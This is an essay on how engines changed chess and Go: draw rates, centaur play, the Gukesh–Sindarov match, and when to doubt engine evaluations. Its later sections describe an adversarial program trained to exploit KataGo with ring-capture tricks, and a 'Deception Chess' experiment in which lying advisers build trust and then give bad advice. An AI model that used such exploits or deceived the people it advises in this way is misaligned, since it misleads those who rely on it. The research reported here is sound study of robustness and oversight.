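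This ought to lead to more draws. White has a small advantage from moving first, and Black prepares mostly to remove it, which an engine can show Black exactly how to do. If White has used a similar engine, both players know the same moves and may reach an equal position before either has had to think independently. Chess is probably a draw with best play, so players who make fewer mistakes should draw more often. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 839 of their 1,000 games in 2018.

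### Do champions draw more often than they used to?

The 2018 world championship match in London seemed to confirm this, though other matches look quite different. Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 regular games in London, which had never happened in a title match. The table shows the results of regular games, excluding tie-breaks, in recent title matches and in the five matches that Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov played between 1984 and 1990, when the best programs were much weaker than either man.

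| Match | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpov–Kasparov, five matches, 1984–1990 | 144 | 104 | 72% |
| Anand–Carlsen, 2013 and 2014 | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| Carlsen–Karjakin, 2016 | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Carlsen–Caruana, 2018 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Carlsen–Nepomniachtchi, 2021 | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Nepomniachtchi–Ding, 2023 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Ding–Gukesh, 2024 | 14 | 9 | 64% |

From 2013 to 2024, champions and challengers drew 60 of 84 games, or 71%. That is almost exactly the rate of Karpov and Kasparov.

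The comparison is flawed because all the older games come from one pair of players, Kasparov and Karpov. They were very evenly matched, with 21 wins for Kasparov and 19 for Karpov, and evenly matched players draw more often. A typical elite pair of the 1980s might have drawn less often, which would mean that the draw rate has risen since then. A proper test would take all games between elite players and compare pairs with the same rating difference, year by year. The table does rule out the idea that engines have made decisive games rare at the top. If every game had a 71% chance of being drawn, about one 12-game match in 60 would consist entirely of draws.

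Even the 2018 draws didn't all come from preparation. Carlsen had good winning chances in the first game, which lasted 115 moves, and in the sixth, engines found a win for Caruana that was much too deep for a person to see. In the last game, Carlsen offered a draw in a better position, with more time on his clock, because he expected to win the tie-break. Caruana was rated only three points below Carlsen, and two players that close would have drawn many games even without engines.

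### Choosing a worse move on purpose

Lichess's formula for winning chances can show when a slightly inferior surprise move pays off.

Suppose that the main line leads to a level position which both players know, so each can expect 50% of the points. The surprise move costs a fifth of a pawn. If the opponent answers it correctly, the player's expected share drops to 48.2%. If the opponent goes wrong and loses the equivalent of a whole pawn, it rises to 57.3%. The gamble breaks even when the opponent makes such a mistake with probability p, where

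48.2 + (57.3 − 48.2) × p = 50

This gives a p of about 0.2, so the worse move is worth playing if the opponent will go wrong more than one time in five. The formula comes from online games, so the exact figure is a poor guide to a title match. But a player loses so little by choosing a slightly inferior move that it doesn't need to work very often.

Engines may have affected openings differently in Go and chess because being predictable does more harm in chess. A Go professional who plays the most popular corner pattern loses little by being predictable, since nearly all of the game is still to come. Go also has practically no draws, because White receives compensation for moving second that includes half a point. In chess, being predictable can leave a player with no chance of winning, so players have a reason to do something different. Beheim, reviewing earlier work on chess, concludes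 that its openings have changed only incrementally in the engine era.

### The Gukesh–Sindarov match

The world championship match in Geneva, which began on 24 November 2026, has already produced a good example of a surprise. The defending champion, Gukesh Dommaraju of India, is playing Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan, and both are 20. The match lasts up to 14 games, and the first player to reach 7½ points wins, according to ABC Color's *Sindarov vuelve a ganar a Gukesh y se adelanta 2-4* (2026). Sindarov won the fifth game after four draws. Gukesh explained in ETV Bharat's *World Chess Championship* (2026) that he couldn't remember his preparation properly, spent a lot of time on the opening and then blundered when he was short of time.

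A player who has just taken the lead usually plays something safe in the next game. Sindarov told reporters that his team expected Gukesh to prepare for the Petroff, a solid defence that often leads to draws. So in game 6, on 30 November, Sindarov chose the Hyperaccelerated Dragon, a sharp form of the Sicilian Defence. Hindustan Times' *World Chess Championship* reports that Sindarov's team had prepared it before the match to use once or twice.

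On move 13, Sindarov gave up a rook for a knight, a sacrifice that ChessBase's *World Championship Game 6* (2026) described as reminiscent of Kasparov. He had prepared that too, according to The New Indian Express' *World Chess Championship*. Carlsen, commentating on the broadcast, imagined Gukesh wondering "am I playing Sindarov or his prep here". He added that when an opponent makes such a sacrifice quickly, you can tell he knows something about it and that your position is probably no better than his. Players facing a sacrifice used to ask whether the opponent had calculated correctly, and now they also have to consider that an engine may have already checked it.

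Gukesh had 120 minutes for his first 40 moves and used almost 95 minutes on the first 20. ETV Bharat's *Game 6 Gukesh vs Sindarov* (2026) quotes him saying he could not recall his notes. On move 19, in a position that was neither winning nor losing, Sindarov could have repeated moves for a draw, but he played on. Gukesh then made three weak moves and resigned on move 25, leaving Sindarov ahead 4–2 on 30 November with eight games to go.

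One game is limited evidence, especially since Carlsen also thought Gukesh was having a poor year. The reports also don't establish that Sindarov's opening was objectively inferior, so it is an example of surprise rather than of a deliberately worse move. But the game shows that engine preparation can lead to wild play as well as quiet play. Four of the match's six games were drawn, which is also close to the usual rate.

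### Faster games and shuffled pieces

Players can also reduce the value of preparation by playing faster games. A player who meets a surprise has to respond before he has understood it, and both sides make more mistakes once they run out of memorised moves. After their 12 draws in 2018, Carlsen and Caruana played a rapid tie-break, and Carlsen won the first three games. If the match in Geneva is level after 14 games, it will also go to faster games. But the chess gets worse with less time. A fast game can be decisive only because both players had too little time to find good moves, and a prepared surprise may be even more effective when the opponent can't think about it for long.

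Freestyle chess attacks memorisation more directly. It shuffles the pieces on the back row and gives both players the same arrangement, under two conditions: the bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, and the king must stand somewhere between the rooks. The number of possible starting positions follows from these rules. Each bishop has four squares to choose from, which gives 16 combinations. The queen can go on any of the six remaining squares, and the two knights can occupy the next five in 10 ways. The last three squares must hold a rook, the king and a rook in that order. The total is

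4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960

The players learn their starting position only shortly before the game. A team with engines could analyse all 960 positions in advance, but no player could memorise a useful amount about each. Bobby Fischer introduced this form of chess in 1996, before engines had overtaken the best players, because he disliked how much of the game people learned by heart. Carlsen, who gave up the world title in 2023, helped to found a professional circuit for it that began in 2025.

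Freestyle players still analyse their games with engines afterwards and can learn the same general lessons, such as when to push a rook's pawn or give up material for activity, so their styles could converge even if their openings don't. Some starting positions give White a bigger advantage than the traditional one, so organisers sometimes have opponents play each position twice, once with each colour. Whether Freestyle produces fewer draws than ordinary chess is hard to judge because many of its events have used fast time limits, which lead to more decisive games whatever the starting position. A fair comparison would need the same players and the same amount of time.

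## Does a human still add anything to an engine?

A centaur is a human and an engine playing as one side. In the 2000s, centaurs usually did better than engines alone. By 2014 their lead was small, and by 2017 it was too small to detect. People still contribute to chess analysis, but mostly before the game, when they decide what to study and which lines a human player can use.

### Kasparov's experiment in León

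After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a computer during the game. He tried it in June 1998 in León, Spain, in a six-game match against Veselin Topalov, who later became world number one. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that neither player had to worry about tactical blunders, so both could concentrate on strategy. The match ended 3–3, whereas a month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess without computers. He concluded that the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

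The León match suggests that engines narrow the gap between a stronger and a weaker player, though ten games are little evidence. The match couldn't show whether a centaur (a human playing with an engine) is better than an engine, because no engine played alone.

### Two amateurs and three home computers

The first big test came in 2005, when the chess server Playchess held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. The organisers called this freestyle chess, which is unrelated to the shuffled-piece game of the same name. About 50 teams entered the qualifier, and grandmasters joined for the main event. Each side had 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move.

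The chess computer Hydra, which had just beaten Michael Adams decisively, entered the 2005 Freestyle tournament twice, on 16 and 32 processors. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both entries were eliminated before the quarter-finals. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the $10,000 first prize. Their American ratings were 1685 and 1381, far below master level. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had a helper.

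Kasparov concluded from this that a "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

The winners described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary PCs, none with more than 512 megabytes of memory, and relied mainly on two commercial engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they usually chose at most three candidates, from their own experience or the engines' suggestions. They divided the lines between themselves, and when one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the two engines' evaluations.

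They had also prepared heavily. Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of engine games. On move 7 he played a more common move than the one he normally preferred, because he expected Dobrov to answer it without much thought. Dobrov did, and then began to take two or three minutes a move, so the amateurs guessed his preparation had run out. On move 23 they rejected the move nearly every engine favoured and played one that would force Dobrov to misplace his queen if he wanted to advance his centre pawns, and they went on to win the game.

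The amateurs' victory took skill, but it is weak support for a general law. They won the final with one win and three draws, and in an earlier round they had reached a position they thought was probably lost. They were weak only at playing chess unaided. They knew their openings and engines extremely well, so "better process" includes a lot of expertise that another pair of amateurs would lack.

Kasparov's point about strong humans has wider support. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who organised and reported on many centaur tournaments, writes in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) that chess masters did rather badly in the early ones because they knew too little about computers.

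The date of the amateurs' win matters because the engines of 2005 were only about as strong as the best humans, so they left a person far more to correct than today's engines do. People often retell the story without its date, or with the wrong one. *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer*, in strategy+business, puts the win in the 1990s, and *How To Become A Centaur* states in the present tense that a centaur beats a computer playing alone.

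### How long did the advantage last?

Machines soon did better. A team from the United Arab Emirates that ran Hydra won the second tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. In June 2007, a 32-processor computer called Mission Control, playing alone, came first among 112 entrants in the main stage of the sixth tournament. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that Mission Control then finished only sixth in the final, which Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an international master. Rajlich had written Rybka, one of the strongest engines of the time, so his success isn't typical of what a human could add.

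Nickel attributes such reversals to preparation. Centaurs did best in all-play-all events, where they knew their opponents in advance. In open tournaments, they learned who their opponent was only shortly before the game, so they had less time to find a suitable opening.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 study, used Stockfish 4 to grade the moves in 850 centaur performances from 2005 to 2008 and 849 by engines alone. A performance is one competitor's games in one event or part of a match. Centaurs had 85 of the 100 highest rates of agreement with Stockfish's first choice. By average error, which is usually the safer measure, they had slightly fewer than half of the best performances. But about half of the engine performances came from matches with longer time limits, and these were the ones with low errors, so the study doesn't settle which side played better.

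The Freestyle Battle of 2014 gives the best direct comparison. Each of the thirty players played every other player once, with 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, players could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. Nickel published the results of the games between centaurs and engines after 18 of the 29 rounds.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaurs' share of points |
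|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic (private engine) | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

A 56% score corresponds to a lead of about 40 rating points. Part of that lead arises because the centaurs happened to have White in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, and weighting the two colours equally reduces the lead to about 31 points. With so few games, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the results don't quite rule out equal strength.

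The competitors also had different computers. Cryptic ran on unusually powerful hardware and scored evenly against the centaurs, so a faster machine may have helped as much as a human partner. And every engine "playing alone" used an opening book, a file of prepared moves that a person had chosen for it, so the table measures only what a human added during the game.

A team led by Anson Williams won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20½ points out of 29 (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Williams had already won two tournaments for centaurs (humans playing with engines) in 2007, which suggests skill. But centaurs made up about five-sixths of the 2014 field, so one of them would probably have won even if the humans added nothing.

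In 2017 Zor, an engine playing alone, won the next big tournament on the same server, and the best centaur came third. In the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a participant called Ozymandias calculated performance ratings after about 20 rounds. Leaving out a player with a single game, the top four were two engines, at 2600 and 2594, and two centaurs, at 2589 and 2588. About nine games in ten were drawn. At that rate, a rating based on 20 games has a standard error of about 25 points, so the 11-point gap between the best engine and the best centaur is too small to show which was stronger. Ozymandias had also changed some results that he blamed on accidents such as mouse slips. Among players with at least 15 games in one mode, the two lowest-rated were centaurs.

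In *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still believed that a centaur played better than an engine, but called the difference negligible and said the choice between them had become a matter of style. Anicker goes further, writing that by 2017 human intervention could only make the machines play worse. The tournament can't show who is right. A proper test would give both sides the same engine, computer and opening book, and add a person to one side. Nobody seems to have run such a test on a large scale, and the server that hosted the 2014 and 2017 events has since closed, at least for now.

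It is therefore reasonable to date the end of the advantage to between 2014 and 2017, but the evidence is thin. Those years are about a decade after the amateurs' win. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports that the writer Gwern forecast a similar limit, ten years, for useful human–machine teams in general.

### When nearly every game is a draw

Draws had become a problem in correspondence chess by 2017, even though it might seem the best place to look for a lasting human contribution. Players send each other moves and have nearly unlimited time to analyse, and their international federation doesn't forbid engines, so almost any serious player can be a centaur. That year Jef Kaan, who played both correspondence and centaur chess, wrote in the *$20,000 ICUC* thread that the centaur tournaments were heading toward the same problem.

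Draws limit how far ahead a better player can finish. If 90% of games are drawn, a player who wins all the others scores 0.9 × ½ + 0.1, or 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 rating points. You would expect many draws if humans add nothing, but many draws would also hide a small human contribution. Most of the decisive games in the 2017 tournament didn't test human judgement. Thomas Zipproth, who developed an opening book for engines, attributed them mainly to mistakes in opening books and to a few weak opponents.

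The participants discussed changing the rules. Zipproth suggested making everyone play certain sharp openings, such as the King's Gambit, with both colours. Ozymandias wanted to ban the Marshall Attack, a defence to the Ruy Lopez that White no longer knew how to beat, and then other defences as players solved them. Correspondence chess already had tournaments with prescribed openings. Such rules produce more decisive games because players start from less balanced positions and have more chances to go wrong, but they don't make human advice any better.

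### When does overriding the engine pay?

Suppose a person sometimes rejects the engine's move and plays her own. A fraction p of these overrides improve the position by g pawns, and the rest make it worse by l pawns. On average she gains

p × g − (1 − p) × l

which is positive only when

p > l / (g + l)

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the condition.

| Situation | Gain if right (g) | Loss if wrong (l) | Must be right more than |
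|---|---|---|---|
| Engine that often makes large errors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Very strong engine | 0.05 | 0.30 | 86% |
| Choice between two nearly equal moves | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% |

As engines improve, their mistakes get smaller, so a human gains less by correcting them, while the human's own mistakes do as much damage as before. In the second row, a player who is right 80% of the time still loses 0.02 pawns per override on average.

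Overriding also takes time. Nickel notes that centaurs have to enter their moves by hand, while an engine playing alone can keep calculating during the opponent's turn and often reply at once. If the lost time is worth c pawns, the threshold rises to (l + c) / (g + l). With c = 0.02 and the other values from the second row, she would have to be right 91% of the time.

This is harder than it sounds, because p counts only the positions where she and the engine disagree. Imagine 1,000 positions with two plausible moves each. The engine picks the better one in 98% of them and the player in 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 116 positions, and she is right in 18 of those, or about 16%. To be right in 86% of the disagreements, she would have to pick the better move in about 99.7% of all positions, which would make her a much better judge than the engine.

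Errors aren't really independent, and a sensible player would override the engine only in types of position that engines are known to misjudge. She can also stick to moves that the engine rates almost equally, where a wrong choice does little harm. Kaan described doing this in 2017. He compared several engines' evaluations and, at critical points, picked an aggressive move from their suggestions when he felt intuitively that an attack might follow.

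### What people still contribute

A person can help an engine by choosing which moves it analyses. In one game of the 2014 tournament, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, but several engines rated it no better than a draw. He trusted them and traded into a level endgame. His opponent had noticed the check because Komodo was analysing it on his own computer. In Nickel's tests afterwards, Stockfish took three minutes to find the winning move, and Houdini ran for 80 minutes before its analysis showed even a slight hint of it. When someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the winning idea, a rook sacrifice, in about half a minute.

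Today's engines would probably need less help with that position. Computers can also take over choosing between engines, as Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) points out. The post describes a system by Tom Zahavy and his colleagues that combines up to ten programs trained for different strategies, starting with AlphaZero, and plays better than AlphaZero alone. In chess, then, machines already do part of what Kasparov (2017), in a commentary for Fortune, claimed a machine can never do, which is think up new directions for AI to explore, and this weakens his claim.

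Human direction is still useful in preparing for a particular opponent. Alvin Alcala, who came second in 2014, noticed that an engine playing alone had lost with the French Defence in round 5. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how he prepared for the same defence because he expected the engine to be predictable. Preparing for a person takes more complicated judgement. Cramton and Stephen considered what Dobrov usually played, which move he would answer automatically and what his use of the clock revealed. Sindarov's team did similar work when they expected Gukesh to prepare for the Petroff. Engines like Maia can estimate how often players of a given strength will go wrong in a position, but those estimates don't account for a particular opponent having lost the day before and being short of sleep.

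Professionals mostly play without an engine, so they also need analysis they can remember, and an engine's first choice may be too hard to remember. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one opening line gives a player an advantage of 0.30 pawns and she has a 60% chance of remembering it. A simpler line gives her 0.20 pawns, and she has a 95% chance of remembering it. If forgetting either line leaves her at a disadvantage of 0.30 pawns, the first gives an average advantage of 0.06 pawns and the second about 0.18.

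A coach can improve those odds by cutting side lines, choosing openings that lead to similar positions and giving her a reason for each difficult move. The reason also helps when the opponent leaves the prepared line. A player who remembers 15 perfect moves without understanding them may have no idea what to do on the 16th. Kasparov writes in *Deep Thinking* that young players who grew up with engines don't always understand the reasons for their moves.

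## When should an expert believe an engine, and when doubt it?

Kasparov, playing Black, resigned the second game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue just after the machine attacked his queen with a rook. He could probably have drawn by moving the queen deep into White's half of the board, giving up a bishop. He would then have made a quiet rook move, threatening to check the white king repeatedly. A player can claim a draw when the same position comes up three times, so someone who can keep giving check doesn't lose, however much material he is behind.

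Kasparov had considered the queen move but discarded it as "desperate and pointless", according to his own account, quoted in the forum thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*. People following the match on the internet analysed the position with strong engines and found the draw overnight. It was hard to find. A participant in another thread, *Deep Blue*, recalls that several people spent all night using every computer they had to convince everyone else. A column in The Independent reported that one computer seemed to refute the idea by pushing White's h-pawn. More analysis showed that Black could reply by pushing his own h-pawn, which gives the queen an extra check many moves later.

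The usual explanation for the resignation is that Kasparov assumed Deep Blue would have found a draw if there was one. He had some reason to, because earlier in the game it had played a quiet bishop move that kept his pieces shut in instead of taking a chance to win two pawns. He thought that choice too sophisticated for a computer. A machine that could play like that seemed unlikely to miss a series of checks, since computers were best at calculation. But Deep Blue searched only to a limited depth, and this draw was probably beyond it.

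He also had little to lose by testing the assumption, since resigning guaranteed him zero points and playing on would have taken only some effort. A draw was worth half a point, so even if he put the chance of an oversight at one in ten, playing on was worth 0.05 points on average. He lost the match by one point, so a draw in this game would have tied it if the other results had stayed the same.

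### Following moves without knowing why

Players hardly ever play serious games against engines now, but they rely on them to prepare. They accept an engine's move and evaluation, then go on to the next position. This is reasonable most of the time, because the evaluation is usually about right. But the evaluation describes what happens if an engine plays the rest of the game.

Suppose an engine rates a position as exactly equal, but Black has only one move that holds on each of the next eight turns. A player who finds the right move 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of finding all eight. She will probably get into trouble even though the evaluation is correct. She can test this at home by playing the position against the engine with its suggestions hidden.

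A player who prepares an engine's move without learning the reason for it may only notice that she doesn't understand it during a game, as Gukesh seems to have done in Geneva when he couldn't recall his notes. Knowing the reason also makes her more likely to notice when it doesn't apply and the engine has made a mistake.

### Advantages that lead nowhere

A fortress is a position in which the weaker side has less material but the stronger side can't break through. In a simple example, White has a king, bishop and pawn against a lone black king. The pawn is on the right edge of the board and must reach the corner to become a queen, but the corner is a dark square and the bishop moves only on light ones. If Black's king reaches the corner, White can't drive it out. White can either let the king shuffle back and forth or take away its last legal move, which is stalemate, and both lead to a draw.

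By the usual count White is four points ahead, so a program that only adds up material will show a winning advantage. Searching deeper doesn't help much, because every line still ends with White four points ahead. A person can see that no white piece will ever control the corner, however many moves are played.

Programmers can fix this example with a special rule or an endgame database. It is harder to write a rule for a fortress with many pieces and a wall of blocked pawns, because a single square may decide whether it holds. Neural networks recognise some of these positions, but it's hard to say how often today's engines still misjudge them.

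A player can often spot a false advantage by letting the engine play both sides. A real advantage should lead to something, such as winning a pawn or attacking the king. If the evaluation stays at +2 for 30 moves while the pieces go back and forth, the position is probably a draw. The rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

### Evaluations that change with the engine

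People have disagreed since 1997 about whether the final position of Kasparov's game was a draw. IBM published logs of Deep Blue's calculations for each move, and ChessBase's *Komodo 8* later compared them with notes by the grandmaster John Nunn and analysis by Komodo 8, a much newer engine. In *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, one participant writes that Nunn considered the position a draw but that Kasparov's 2017 book *Deep Thinking* calls it lost. Another insists that every line ends in a drawn seven-piece endgame, and a third claims to have shown that White wins in all of them. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls it "a possibly drawn position".

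If White is winning after all, Kasparov judged the position correctly in 1997 and the overnight analysts were wrong. Resigning was still a mistake, because Deep Blue would have had to find the win.

This is an unusually difficult position, but evaluations often change when a new engine comes out or an old one runs for longer. Anyone who keeps a file of opening analysis should therefore note which engine produced each evaluation and how long it ran. The newer evaluation is more likely to be right, but it can still be wrong, since even Stockfish 19 loses some pairs of games to Stockfish 18.

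Asking a second engine helps only if it makes different mistakes. Strong engines increasingly learn in the same way, and in Go this has left most of them with the same blind spot.

### A weak program that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The training resembled self-play, but the program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

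The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and this attacker lost its next 1,000 games. They trained another attacker against the corrected KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself.

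The new attacker found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. A person would see that the ring was running out of empty points and rescue it, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often collapses one move before the attacker captures the ring.

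The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than any professional in ordinary play. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

Yet human amateurs easily beat the attacker. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent this circle because they put all players in a single order.

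Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat any human or machine. He also beat Leela Zero, and other people have beaten several more programs in the same way. Pelrine understood the idea and could adapt it, but the attacking program itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong program, because it was still predicting KataGo's replies.

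KataGo had been available since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Rings like these are rare in ordinary games, and someone who uses an engine to check whether a group is safe has little reason to verify the answer.

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program isn't superhuman if strong human players can beat it. If superhuman means winning a match against the best human, the objection is correct for any program that loses to a professional who knows how to exploit it. But KataGo still judges ordinary positions far better than a professional does, and that is what matters to most people who use it for study.

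### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its self-play games (0.08% at first) from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The team overlaps with Wang's. For one defence, the researchers went through nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. The other defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs almost certainly all use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods of points. Wu had therefore suggested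 that these programs learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program about as strong as a top professional using a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly.

The table shows how well newly trained attackers did against each defence. All the attackers relied on capturing rings. The 27% comes from the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

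| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on them for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
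| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. An attacker from outside the nine rounds won 81% of its games when the defended KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting KataGo from any one attacker took little computing power, but the protection hardly extended to the next attacker, even when a person could barely tell the two rings apart. No published defence since seems to have solved the problem.

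The transformer's failure suggests that self-play is the cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a deeper transformer would do better. A program that plays only against itself has an opponent with the same blind spot, so it rarely loses because it misjudged a ring and has little opportunity to learn from the mistake.

It matters to users whether these are a couple of bugs or examples of a great many errors. The researchers found at least one weakness that has nothing to do with rings. KataGo would give away two stones, apparently to capture one back, even though the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade the recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when it searched 512 positions a move, but worked less well against deeper search. Most of the successful attacks still used rings, which may be partly because the researchers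 usually started from an attacking program that already used them, but one that started without them learned to use them too.

### Catching an engine in a contradiction

Pelrine could tell that KataGo was wrong because the ring is easy for a person to understand. Most of an engine's mistakes are beyond a human's ability to judge. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose looking for pairs of answers that can't both be right. Suppose f(x) is the engine's evaluation of position x for the player whose turn it is, and m(x) is the same position with White and Black exchanged. The rules treat both sides alike, so

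f(m(x)) = f(x)

must hold. If the engine evaluates one as winning and the other as level, at least one evaluation is wrong, and even a beginner can say so.

They used four such checks on Leela Chess Zero.

- Mirroring exchanges White and Black, as above.
- Rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.
- A forced move, where a player has only one legal move, shouldn't change the evaluation.
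- The engine's own recommended move should leave the evaluation about where it was, because the evaluation already assumes best play.

Leela's scale runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 equals a quarter of a point in the expected score. Fluri and colleagues set Leela to examine 400 positions per evaluation.

| Check | Positions tested | Differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
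|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%), Leela's evaluation changed drastically after its own preferred move. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. The estimate then fell to zero because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

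The rotation figures make Leela look worse than it is in practice, because those positions came from placing pieces at random and rarely occur in real games. Searching eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But an algorithm that looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling. Stockfish also failed on some positions in every type of check, although its numbers aren't directly comparable with Leela's.

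A contradiction doesn't show which of the two evaluations is wrong. In the rook example, the later one is more believable because the search had got closer to the checkmate. Consistency doesn't prove much either. An engine that evaluated every position as level would pass all four checks. KataGo would also pass the recommended-move check for most of a game in which it is about to lose a ring, because its confidence stays above 99% from one move to the next. The checks are best at finding errors that appear or disappear with small changes, and they can all miss a stable error.

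The recommended-move check is still useful to an ordinary player and needs no special software. She plays out the engine's line on the board, pausing at each move to let the engine search again. If the evaluation drops sharply partway through, the original evaluation was probably wrong.

### Advisers who lie

An engine gives wrong advice only by accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, suggested a chess experiment in which some advisers give it on purpose. He wanted to know whether AI systems that people couldn't trust could still give them useful help with AI safety. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the first game. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from three people who are stronger still. One adviser wants the player to win and the other two want him to lose, but he doesn't know which is which.

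Zane managed to organise only two games, and the weak player won one and lost one. No engine gave advice in either game, but the opponents were Chess.com computer players set to amateur strength.

In the first game, Zane was the honest adviser to the player, Alex. The two liars gave mostly good advice in the first half to gain Alex's trust. At one point Zane recommended a queen move that an engine later showed to be bad, and a liar talked Alex out of it. Later Zane suggested a pawn push that he thought would lead to a simple win, but it looked so suspicious that Alex chose something else. Alex won, even though at the end he thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser. It helped that his opponent gave away a pawn and made other simple mistakes.

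The second player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900. On move 22 a liar urged him to capture a rook. The honest adviser called it a horrible blunder, but Max was short of time and took the rook, and his opponent took his queen. Max later said he had been sure this adviser was lying but had thought there was only one liar. The advisers had trouble explaining anything more than a move or two ahead to a beginner, so they argued about general principles, and a liar can usually find a principle that supports a bad move.

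Two games are too few to show how often deception works, and Max's confusion about chess notation and his lack of time would have hurt him even with honest advisers. But the games suggest that a wider gap in skill makes it harder to use advice you can't trust, because the weaker player can follow less of the evidence. Max could have checked the move that lost his queen himself, since the refutation was a single capture.

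### What a better average guarantees

An engine's strength is an average over the positions that come up in its games. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one position in 10,000 contains a dangerous ring, and that an engine misjudges all of these but only 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is

0.9999 × 1% + 0.0001 × 100% ≈ 1.01%

Fixing the weakness would improve the average by about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice in an ordinary match. But if an opponent can steer the game towards a ring, the engine will be wrong nearly every time. The average is still correct for typical games, but it doesn't apply to games steered this way.

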